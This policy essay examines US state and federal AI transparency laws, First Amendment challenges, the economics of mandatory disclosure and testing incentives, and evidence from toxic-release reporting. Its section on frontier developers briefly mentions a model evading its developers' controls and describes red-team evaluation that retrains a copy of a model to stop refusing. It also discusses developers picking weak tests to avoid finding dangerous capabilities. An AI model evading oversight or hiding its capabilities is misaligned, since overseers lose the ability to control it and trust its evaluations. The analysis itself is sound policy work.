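President Trump then tried to act without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement, under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that neither the president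 nor the commission has the authority to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and New York and Illinois both completed their laws after Trump signed his order. Federal pressure can still affect state law before a court rules. In May 2026, while xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving notice. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the change, but legislators in other states will have noticed it.

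Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It followed a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered in June. The FRONTIER Act would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those subjects make up most of what California, New York and Illinois require.

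In November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would set a federal floor instead. State laws that protect people more than the federal law would remain in force, and weaker ones would be preempted. She has not released the full text, and a floor would still lead to disputes over which state laws are more protective. If the federal law allowed ten days for an incident report but required an explanation of the cause, a court would have to decide whether New York's rule, which sets a shorter deadline but requires less information, was more protective.

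By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any of these bills. Any that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That makes a federal floor more likely than a broad ban on state rules, though the bill would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

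### One federal rule or several state rules

Technology companies argue for a federal rule mostly on grounds of cost. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules would burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's chief economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

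This is a weak argument against the frontier laws in particular. Nearly all of the estimated saving, about $561 billion, is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, 131 of which were enacted in 2025 by the same analysis's count. The frontier laws share most of their wording and place their main duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. Sending a similar incident report to three offices is a nuisance, but one that a company able to train Heron can afford.

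A better argument for a federal rule is that the risks are national. A cyberattack that starts with a model in California can shut down a hospital in Ohio, whose residents had no say in SB 53. Even Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill and opposes broad preemption, told the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Federal officials may also be better able to check what companies report. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. A federal regulator could compare those results with a developer's own report, whereas Cal OES has no express power to conduct its own tests.

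But a federal rule that overrides state laws only helps if it replaces them with something useful. The federal evaluation agreements are voluntary, and so is the pre-release access described in a June 2026 White House order. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He has a point, given that California, New York and Illinois passed all their frontier laws in well under two years.

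Supporters of state laws also describe the states as laboratories for policy. CSIS argues that Congress can learn from what states have tried, and notes that the most demanding proposals failed while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. For example, the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York no longer require developers to be able to shut a model down. This record shows what legislators will accept, but not what makes models safer. AEI is usually wary of regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point.

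It will be hard to learn much about safety by comparing the states, because the same few companies operate in all of them. If Illinois's audits lead Heron's developer to fix its biology filter, Californians get the better filter too. Researchers will have no group of similar, unaudited companies for comparison. The states can still learn practical things, such as whether enough competent auditors exist and whether a report written in 72 hours is useful. Those are good reasons to let Illinois try, even if Congress never learns from the results exactly how much difference an audit makes.

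### Can a state make an AI company speak?

A court could also strike down a disclosure law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts are fairly lenient about factual disclosures in commerce, such as a warning on a drum of solvent, but much stricter when a law makes someone express a view on a contested question. Lawfare notes that whether an AI transparency law survives can depend on which level of scrutiny a court applies.

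The first big test concerns AB 2013, a 2024 California law on training data. Since 1 January 2026, a developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians has had to publish a broad summary of its training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources and owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected the data and whether it bought or licensed them. Developers must also disclose whether the datasets include personal data or material under copyright, trademark or patent, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. They don't have to publish the datasets themselves or the model's weights or architecture.

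These summaries can be of limited use. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, learned from her drawings may find the name of a dataset and the dates of collection, but AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Enforcement is also weak, and the state may never act against a developer that posts a few vague paragraphs. AB 2013 has no penalty clause, so the attorney general has to sue under California's general law on unfair competition and can choose not to. Someone also has to notice that a summary is wrong, which is difficult without seeing the data.

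xAI sued to block the law anyway. It argued that AB 2013 compelled speech and that its datasets were trade secrets, so that forced publication would amount to taking its property without compensation. In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. On trade secrets, he found xAI's claims too general, because the company hadn't shown what was distinctive about its own datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which made it harder to believe that compliance would give away anything valuable.

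According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Bernal concluded that AB 2013 probably compelled only commercial speech, because the law gives people information that helps them choose between models. He found xAI too unlikely to win to justify an emergency order, but he didn't decide whether the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supported California's side. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its argument that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI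 Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

A win for California would help the frontier laws, but it might not protect all of their requirements. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose facts they already have, such as where they got their data. Parts of a frontier transparency report are just as factual, including the release date and test results. In a framework, however, the company has to explain what it considers a catastrophic capability and how it would respond, and experts disagree about both. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. An AI company could argue that a compulsory framework likewise makes it take a position on a controversial subject.

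California could answer that each company writes its own framework and is free to say it thinks the risks are small. Bernal's point about helping customers choose is less useful to the state here, because the likely victims of a catastrophe aren't the people buying the model. The climate rulings may help more, because most of the people harmed by emissions aren't part of the sale either. Confidential incident reports look even safer legally, because many industries already file reports with regulators.

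The First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states, so if the courts decided that a compulsory framework was compelled opinion, Congress couldn't solve the problem by passing the same requirement.

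## Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A disclosure law can fail even if courts uphold it, because a company can report only what it knows. If a bad test result would reduce the company's sales or bring lawsuits, a law that makes it publish the result also gives it a reason not to run the test. Whether it runs the test anyway depends largely on how buyers interpret its silence and whether it can fix any problems it finds.

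### Silence as bad news

Economists usually start from an argument that disclosure laws are unnecessary. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in the box and may keep quiet but may not lie. If he says there are at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even if he has no competitors and will never see the buyer again.

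The same reasoning applies when there are many sellers. The seller with the best product discloses its quality to get the best price. This slightly lowers the average quality of the sellers who remain silent, so the best of them now has a reason to disclose too. The process continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. Paul Milgrom reached the same result in 1981, according to Dranove and Jin's 2010 review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. If unravelling always worked, buyers would learn nothing more from a costly disclosure law.

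Grossman's result depends on strong assumptions. The seller knows the quality of his product, buyers know that he knows, and anyone can check his claim at no cost. Buyers also have to pay attention and draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. Dranove and Jin point out that restaurants have usually kept their hygiene scores to themselves until regulators made them publish. Cigarette companies stayed silent for a different reason, which was that advertising one brand as less deadly would have reminded smokers that all brands were harmful and could have shrunk the whole market.

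For hazards, the weakest assumption is that the seller already knows about them. A grocer can count apples at almost no cost, but a solvent maker has to pay for a study to find out whether its product causes cancer, and may decide not to.

### When ignorance pays

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, modeled a firm that must test its product to learn its quality. Testing is free in their model, yet they found that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". When disclosure is voluntary, the firm loses nothing by testing, because it can hide a bad result. Buyers know this, so they take silence as a sign of a bad result, and the firm ends up disclosing whatever it finds. When disclosure is mandatory, a firm that obeys the law stays silent only if it hasn't tested. Buyers then have no reason to assume the worst, so the firm can sell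 an untested product as an average one.

The effect is easier to see when the test costs money. Suppose buyers would pay $100 million in total for a new solvent they knew was safe, and $20 million for one they knew was hazardous. One in four solvents of this kind is hazardous, so buyers would pay $80 million for an untested one. A test costs $10 million and is always accurate.

If disclosure is mandatory and everyone can see whether the company has tested, testing gives it a 75% chance of selling the solvent for $100 million and a 25% chance of selling it for $20 million. That averages $80 million, or $70 million after the $10 million cost of the test. If the company doesn't test, it gets $80 million. It therefore doesn't test, and the law produces no information.

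Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and buyers can't see whether the company has tested. If they assume that nobody tests, they will pay $80 million for a solvent with no published result. A company that secretly tests can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, so it expects 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 80 − 10 = $85 million. That is more than $80 million, so companies start testing. Once buyers expect this, they treat a solvent with no published result as hazardous and offer only $20 million. The company now has to test and disclose to avoid that price, although this leaves it with an average of only $70 million. It would rather promise never to test, but buyers couldn't check that it kept the promise.

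Under forced disclosure, the company will test if it can repair a hazard once it has found it. A repaired solvent is worth $70 million after the cost of the repair, instead of $20 million. Since one test in four finds a hazard, the chance to repair is worth 0.25 × $50 million = $12.5 million on average, which is more than the test costs.

| Situation | Expected return with a test ($ million) | Return without a test ($ million) | What the company does |
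|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure forced, no repair possible | 70 | 80 | Doesn't test |
| Disclosure voluntary, buyers assume nobody tests | 85 | 80 | Tests and hides a bad result |
| Disclosure voluntary, buyers expect testing | 70 | 20 | Tests and discloses |
| Disclosure forced, repair possible | 82.5 | 80 | Tests and repairs |

When no repair is possible in this example, buyers would take the solvent whatever the test showed, so the test changes only the price and the $10 million is wasted. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes such "mere foreknowledge" from information that can raise a thing's value. He concludes that sellers who are allowed to keep quiet investigate too much, and that society does better by making them disclose. The example fits this conclusion, since forced disclosure leads the company to test only when the chance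 to repair is worth more than the test costs. But Shavell assumes that seller and buyer know equally little before the investigation, and that the seller has all the bargaining power.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) considers buyers who value a product differently, so news about its risk changes who should buy it. The firm can't capture all the benefit of that information. If demand is linear, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth only half as much to the firm as to society. Firms therefore test too little under mandatory disclosure. Voluntary disclosure encourages more testing, which can be worth having even though firms hide the bad results.

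In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms also face different testing costs, which buyers can't observe, and this stops unravelling partway. Suppose half the solvent makers can't afford the test. The solvents sold without a result are then a mixture of untested ones and ones that failed, worth $68 million on average. A company with a bad result can keep quiet and collect $68 million for a solvent that buyers would value at $20 million if they knew the truth. But three solvents in eight carry a published good result, whereas if the law forces disclosure and no repair is possible, nobody tests and buyers learn nothing. Polinsky and Shavell show that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, but they couldn't find a simple condition for telling which.

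Companies often have suspicions about what a test will find, and this makes the disincentive to test worse. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) gives the example of a homeowner who suspects that there is water under her house. A surveyor could check, but the owner would have to show buyers the report. If she doesn't hire one, a buyer who doesn't know of her suspicion may pay the price of an average house. Owners of sounder houses pay for surveys to set themselves apart, even when a survey costs more than it is worth to society. Owners are therefore least likely to hire a surveyor when a survey is most likely to find repairable damage.

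### Why companies stay ignorant of the harm they do

In these models the buyer bears the harm, so a hazard lowers the price. Now suppose the solvent also harms people who live near the workshops that use it, and that repair is less effective, so a hazardous solvent is worth $50 million after repair. The chance to repair is worth only $7.5 million to the company, so it skips the $10 million test. If an unrepaired hazard would do $60 million of damage to the neighbours, testing and repairing would save them another $15 million on average. Society would gain $22.5 million from a test that costs $10 million, but the company has no reason to count the neighbours' share unless they can make it pay for the damage.

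In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the American law professor Wendy Wagner argues that courts often fail to reward companies for testing their products, and that their rules reward companies for not testing. Her typical victim develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical, and needs scientific research linking the chemical to the illness in order to sue. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but if it does none, the victim will probably have no case. If it does the research and finds a danger, it may give the victim's lawyer the missing evidence. The courts also give manufacturers no reliable immunity for having run an exemplary testing programme. Wagner concludes that ignorance is the rational choice for manufacturers, and reports that more than 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research.

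That figure fits her theory but doesn't prove it, because toxicity studies are expensive and a company with no fear of lawsuits might skip them to save money. Her account of the incentives is still persuasive, and she recognises that ignorance protects a company less when the harm appears at once, or when the illness is so rare and distinctive that doctors can trace it to one substance.

Wagner's *Commons Ignorance* (2004) describes a similar problem in environmental law. Most of the laws she examines don't require companies to study the harm they may cause, and a company that volunteers bad news is more likely to face fines and new restrictions than to be rewarded. She adds that companies with a lot at stake will spend money to discredit public research that links them to harm. A disclosure law that covers only what a company already knows would leave most of these incentives in place.

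Wagner separates uncertainty that reasonable research could remove from questions that experiments can't answer, and she doesn't blame companies for every gap in knowledge. She cites a calculation about a chemical suspected of causing cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take six million rodents, half of them controls. A law can't sensibly punish a company for not running that experiment.

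### Four ways to make testing worthwhile

The most direct remedy is a duty to test. If the solvent maker has to run the study anyway, it can't protect its price by staying ignorant. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, has traditionally relied on this approach more than the main American law, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). Polinsky and Shavell agree that forced disclosure would not discourage testing if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. For example, American rules make bicycle manufacturers test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. A company can pass the required test without learning anything else about its product. A regulator may also require a test that isn't worth its cost, as in the example where no repair was possible.

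A legislature could instead treat an untested product as hazardous until its maker shows otherwise. The solvent maker would then get $20 million without a test and $70 million on average with one, so it would pay for any test that cost less than $50 million. This puts the burden on the party that can most easily find the answer, and the regulator doesn't have to order each study. It does have to decide what counts as a test, or the company will choose an easy one. *Test Design*, a theoretical paper on sellers who choose what information to provide, finds that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate such markets. In that model, a higher passing standard makes the market better informed.

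Courts could also hold companies liable for hazards they should have known about. Ordinary negligence rules may not be enough, because in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis a firm that takes proper care in making its product owes nothing, so it has the same reasons to avoid testing as it would with no liability. The court would have to treat the failure to investigate as careless in itself. Under strict liability, where the firm pays for harm however careful it was, a duty to disclose no longer discourages testing in the same analysis. Buyers expect compensation, so they pay the same price whatever a test shows, and the firm bears the cost of the hazard whether or not it knows about it.

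Strict liability still requires someone to prove what caused the harm, which the cancer victim in Wagner's example cannot do. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) argues that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate what they have deliberately left unknown. Wagner builds on Alexandra Lahav's proposed "knowledge remedy" so that a lawsuit could produce the missing research on a chemical. Neither strict liability nor Wagner's version works well for a disaster that costs more than the company can pay.

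The remaining remedy is to protect companies that report candidly. A law could reduce the penalties for a company that tested thoroughly, reported what it found and fixed it promptly. This would address Wagner's complaint that good testing brings no reliable immunity. However, people the product has already injured may lose some of their compensation, and too much protection would weaken the company's reasons to make a safe product. Disclosing only to the regulator is a milder form of protection, because the company can report a hazard without frightening its customers.

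Harsher penalties for concealment are not a safe substitute for protecting candid disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, the seller discloses less often when the damages rise or when buyers become more likely to detect the withholding. A plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has disclosed nothing.

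### Where frontier developers fit

Economists built these theories for ordinary products, and they only partly fit frontier developers. The largest developers seem likely to keep testing even if they must disclose the results, contrary to the theories' simplest prediction. A developer can't sell a model as good at programming without measuring that skill, and the same measurement reveals much of what the model could do for a hacker. Developers can also fix much of what they find by retraining the model, filtering its answers or limiting who can use it, so even a bad result is often useful. A developer whose engineers rely on the model every day has an even more direct reason to find out whether it evades their controls.

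A large developer that refused to test would also stand out, because its transparency report has to summarise its risk assessments. If the report on Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, contained no results, journalists and rivals would notice. A start-up below the revenue threshold doesn't have to provide this summary, so outsiders can't tell whether it never tested its model or, like the solvent maker with a bad result, tested and kept quiet.

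Large developers have more freedom in choosing which tests to run and how thorough to make them. Suppose Heron's developer has promised in its framework to add an expensive set of safeguards if the model can give expert-level help with a pathogen. An evaluator could spend a week asking Heron a few hundred questions and recording how often it refuses. Or she could spend two months retraining a copy so that it stops refusing, connecting it to search tools and having virologists check its answers. The longer test is much more likely to show that Heron can give such help. If the company runs only the short one, it can truthfully report that Heron showed no such ability, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the test. A weak test may mislead outsiders more than a missing one, because it puts a reassuring result in the report.

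Customers are unlikely to correct this, because most of the people at risk from a pathogen, like the solvent maker's neighbours, don't buy the product. Developers therefore have stronger commercial reasons to test for failures that would hurt their customers or themselves than for the catastrophes that SB 53 covers. The threat of lawsuits may help a little more than it did with chemicals, since a cyberattack does its damage quickly and can leave records that lead back to a model. But it would be harder to prove that a terrorist needed Heron's help to make a weapon.

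A developer's suspicions about its model also affect how it tests. Heron's engineers use it for months before release, and some will notice odd behaviour long before anyone runs a formal evaluation. If developers behave like the homeowner in Bar-Gill and Porat's example, one that expects to pass will test thoroughly and advertise the result. A developer whose staff are already uneasy has more reason to choose a narrow test, unless it expects to be able to fix the problem.

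The company also decides what to write down. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes discover what a firm knows, for example through subpoenas and testimony under oath. California's attorney general could presumably use such tools in a lawsuit, but Cal OES has to rely on the company's summaries. SB 53 also doesn't define the "assessment" that a company must summarise. Suppose an engineer tries some alarming prompts on Heron and tells a colleague about the answers over lunch. She has learned something about the hazard, but the company could argue that she hasn't made an assessment.

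## Toxic releases: the federal inventory and the Massachusetts planning law

Since the late 1980s, a federal law has required American factories to disclose how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, but it does not limit the releases. The public database of these disclosures, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), gives researchers more than three decades of evidence on whether companies pollute less when their releases are public. Reported releases have fallen a lot, but it is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to disclosure.

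### What factories report

In December 1984 a cloud of methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people in one night. A similar plant in West Virginia had a serious leak the following year. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Section 313 created the inventory, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs. EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?* explains that most federal environmental programmes set standards and specify how plants must operate, whereas the inventory relies on publishing information.

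A plant must report if it meets three conditions, according to EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2025). It must belong to a covered industry or to the federal government, and it must have the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees. It must also manufacture or process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in some other way, such as cleaning machine parts. The list contains 799 individual chemicals and 33 categories. The thresholds are much lower for the most worrying chemicals, such as those that persist in the environment and build up in the body (10 or 100 pounds) and dioxins (a tenth of a gram).

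Suppose the solvent maker from the earlier sections processes 2 million pounds of toluene a year, and 40,000 pounds of it evaporates. The company has to send EPA and the state a form for toluene and each of its other listed chemicals by 1 July. EPA posts each plant's preliminary figures online about two weeks later, according to EPA's *Basics of TRI Reporting*, so neighbours can look them up. If 80,000 pounds evaporates the following year, the inventory requires the company only to report the new figure. Another law might require more, since many plants also need permits that limit what they release into the air or water.

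The company doesn't have to install a meter. If it has no suitable measurements, it can make a "reasonable estimate" from engineering calculations, which a senior manager must certify. This duty is still stronger than reporting only what the company already knows, because a plant with no data has to produce a number. The government decides which chemicals belong on the list, which avoids much of the problem of deliberate ignorance. The solvent maker can't escape reporting toluene by declining to study whether it is toxic.

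### The fall in reported releases

The raw totals are a poor measure of how releases have changed, because Congress and EPA have altered what plants must report. In 2007, for example, metal mines and electric utilities accounted for more than half of the 4.1 billion pounds of reported releases, but neither industry had to report in 1988. EPA therefore calculates a separate trend for manufacturers, using only the chemicals they have reported consistently. On that basis, their releases fell 61% between 1988 and 2007, according to EPA's *2007 Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Public Data Release Report* (2009).

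The constant list is fairer than the raw total but omits many chemicals. According to a note in EPA's *TRI Total Disposal or Other Releases by Industry, 2007* (2009), it excludes every chemical that EPA added in 1990, 1994 or 1995, along with ammonia, hydrochloric acid, sulphuric acid and several others. If a factory replaced a solvent on the original list with one that EPA added in 1994, the series would show a reduction even if the new solvent was just as harmful.

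Later figures also show large falls. The 25-year figure comes from an EPA press release, *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025).

| Period | Whose releases | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 to 2007 | Manufacturers, for chemicals they reported throughout | 61% |
| 1998 to 2023 | Companies handling listed chemicals | 54% |
| 2001 to 2007 | All reporting plants | 27% |
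| 2014 to 2023 | All reporting plants except natural gas processors | 21% |

A few industries can dominate these totals. Releases from metal mines fell by 49% between 2001 and 2007, to 1.15 billion pounds. That drop of about 1.1 billion pounds made up roughly 70% of the national decline in those years. Mines handle enormous quantities of rock, and the amount of a listed metal in the rock can change from year to year, so much of the drop may have had nothing to do with public pressure.

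EPA (2009) looked separately at plants that reported less than 100,000 pounds of releases in 2001, which made up over 85% of all facilities. Their combined releases rose between 2001 and 2007, while those of plants above that threshold fell. Some of this contrast is a statistical artefact, because plants with unusually low figures in one year tend to report more later, and plants with unusually high figures tend to report less. But the contrast still suggests that publication didn't lead to steady improvement everywhere.

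Electric utilities had a similar influence in the following decade. Their releases to air and land fell by about 290 million pounds between 2014 and 2023, roughly a third of the national decline. EPA notes that only power plants burning coal or oil have to report. A utility that replaces a coal plant with a gas one therefore removes the coal plant's releases from the inventory without adding any for the gas plant. Low gas prices gave utilities a reason to switch regardless of any pressure from disclosure.

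### Did pollution fall as much as the figures?

Plants write their own reports, so the figures need checking against independent data. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from EPA's pollution monitors and found that the large drops companies reported were not always matched by similar drops in the monitor readings.

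This doesn't prove that the companies lied, because a monitor may be some distance from the plant and also picks up the same chemical from traffic or from businesses too small to report. So the study added a test based on Benford's Law, a pattern found in many kinds of data, in which about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. If the monitors' readings follow such a pattern, honest and careful reports of the same chemical should too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not. Fabrication could explain this, but so could thousands of managers rounding off their guesses.

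Reporting may also improve with time. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied the same kind of test to lead and found that the data had become more accurate. This helps people who use the inventory today, but it makes the long-term trend harder to interpret, because part of any change between an early report and a later one may come from better estimates.

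A more basic problem is that reporting thresholds can make a small reduction look like a large one. If a workshop uses 10,500 pounds of a cleaning solvent one year and 9,900 pounds the next, and a third of it evaporates each year, its releases fall from 3,500 pounds to 3,300. But its reported releases fall to zero, because it no longer has to file once its use drops below 10,000 pounds.

Using Massachusetts data, Bennear (2008) found in *What do we really know?* that reporting thresholds could account for up to 40% of the observed decline in reported releases there. This is an upper estimate for one state, so it can't simply be subtracted from the national trend, but it is large enough that a big reported decline could conceal a fairly modest real one. SB 53's compute threshold could make reports misleading in the same way if a developer found a way to train an equally capable model with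 slightly fewer operations and so fell below the threshold.

### How much of the fall did disclosure cause?

Even a real fall in pollution might have happened without the inventory. Researchers can't compare the trend before and after disclosure, because there were no comparable national records before the inventory began. They also can't compare factories that had to disclose with similar factories that didn't, because the duty to report applied to manufacturers across the country at once. Researchers have had to look for less direct evidence.

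Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied how the stock market reacted in June 1989, when EPA first published the inventory data. The paper used an event study, which estimates how a company's shares would normally have moved that day, given the rest of the market, and treats any difference from the actual movement as the effect of the news. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of publication. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures.

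This is good evidence that investors learned something new from the data, but weaker evidence that they would punish pollution itself, since they may have been expecting lawsuits or stricter rules. A loss of $4.1 million is small for a large listed manufacturer and would not by itself justify an expensive new process.

Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the data came out went on to reduce their emissions more than others in their industries. This fits the theory that investors' reactions made managers act. But the companies that surprised investors most may also have had unusually high emissions that year, or the most waste that they could cheaply eliminate. Either could have led to a larger reduction even if the share price hadn't moved.

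Stricter regulation is the main rival explanation. In 1990 Congress ordered EPA to set technology standards for 189 hazardous air pollutants, many of which were also in the inventory. An international agreement to protect the ozone layer led the United States to phase out 1,1,1-trichloroethane, a common degreasing solvent, by 1996, so factories had to stop releasing it regardless of local opinion. Disclosure may have helped bring about the air rules, because the first figures came out while Congress was considering them.

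Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* examined this explanation for petroleum refineries by linking their reported releases to Census data on each plant and using differences between states. Her results suggest that the reductions in toxic releases may have been partly a by-product of conventional limits on other pollutants. The equipment a refinery installs to meet one of these limits often captures some toxic chemicals as well. The finding covers only one heavily regulated industry, so disclosure might have mattered more for factories that faced fewer rules.

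Changes in output could also lower releases, but they can't be the whole explanation, because manufacturers' releases fell by 15% between 2014 and 2023 while their contribution to national output grew by 13%. However, releases per dollar of output can fall even if no factory changes its methods, for example when a country makes more microchips and fewer chemicals.

From 1991 to 1995, EPA ran a voluntary programme called 33/50, in which companies pledged to cut releases of 17 highly toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by the end of 1992 and 50% by the end of 1995. Without the inventory, EPA would have struggled to set the baseline or check the pledges. It is hard to say whether a company that kept its pledge was responding to disclosure or to EPA's request.

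The later study *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) looked at 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009, all of which had to report their toxic emissions. Plants with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions and also emitted less. Because every plant had the same legal duty, this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity, but not completely, since towns with several newspapers may also have wealthier residents or more active environmental groups.

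Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, credits the inventory with a significant voluntary reduction in releases beyond what the law required. The evidence supports a more cautious claim, that disclosure probably led some companies to reduce their releases, especially where investors or reporters took notice. Nobody has shown that it caused most of the 61% fall. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, goes further and argues that persuasion and economic pressure don't drive changes in environmental behaviour. It finds disclosure most promising when it works through the law. EPA uses the inventory this way, to identify plants that may be violating other regulations or their permits. Cal OES can't do the same with a summary of an AI model's risks, because California sets no limits on those risks.

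### The Massachusetts law and its compulsory plan

Massachusetts passed its Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989. Companies covered by the act must report how much of each listed chemical they use, as well as how much they release or turn into waste. They must also write a plan for using less of each chemical, but they don't have to carry it out. The act set a statewide goal of halving toxic waste by 1997 but set no limits for individual factories.

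To write the plan, managers must work out how much of the chemical each process in the factory consumes, identify ways to use less, and estimate what each option would cost or save. A state-certified planner must approve the plan, and the company must update it every two years. The full document stays at the factory, where state officials can inspect it, and the company sends the state only a summary. Companies also pay a fee, which helps fund free technical advice and a research institute at the University of Massachusetts Lowell.

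According to Massachusetts's own figures, companies' use of toxic chemicals fell by about 40% during the 1990s, the waste they generated fell by more than half, and releases fell even further. These figures adjust for production, so a factory that doubled its output while using the same amount of solvent would count as having halved its use. They don't show how much of the decline would have happened without the law, and Bennear's finding about thresholds came from this state's data.

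A comparison between states is more informative. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare plants in 14 states that adopted what she calls management-based regulation with plants elsewhere. This category, which includes the Massachusetts act, requires companies to review their production processes and develop their own goals and procedures, but doesn't tell them what level of risk to reach or how to reach it. According to EPA's summary of the research, the pounds of toxic chemicals released fell by more at plants in the 14 states than at plants elsewhere.

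Every plant in the comparison already had to report to the federal inventory, so the study measures what planning laws added to disclosure. This makes it more relevant to SB 53 than most studies of the inventory, since California also requires a plan. The main weakness is that states chose whether to pass these laws, and states concerned enough about pollution to require plans may also inspect factories more often. The laws also combined several measures, and in Massachusetts the free advice could account for part of any effect. The study also relies on the plants' own reports.

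*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* uses the dates when states adopted pollution prevention programmes, together with the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, and also finds strong evidence that such measures can affect toxic releases. The federal act was partly a disclosure law, because it required factories to report how they recycled and treated their waste.

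A plan that nobody has to follow can still reduce pollution, probably because managers learn more from writing it than from adding up their emissions. The solvent maker knows from the inventory that 40,000 pounds of toluene evaporated last year, a loss of $32,000 if toluene costs 80 cents a pound. The published total might embarrass the company, but it doesn't show where the vapour came from or what it would cost to contain. An engineer writing the plan might discover that most of the vapour comes from one open tank, and that a $50,000 cover would pay for itself in under two years.

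This mechanism only leads to reductions that a company would want to make once it knew about them. If the cover cost $2 million, the engineer could record that in the plan and the company could lawfully keep losing the toluene. An AI developer would probably save less. Better monitoring of a model that writes the company's own code may prevent expensive mistakes, but a filter that stops customers from asking about pathogens costs money and frustrates customers who are biologists.

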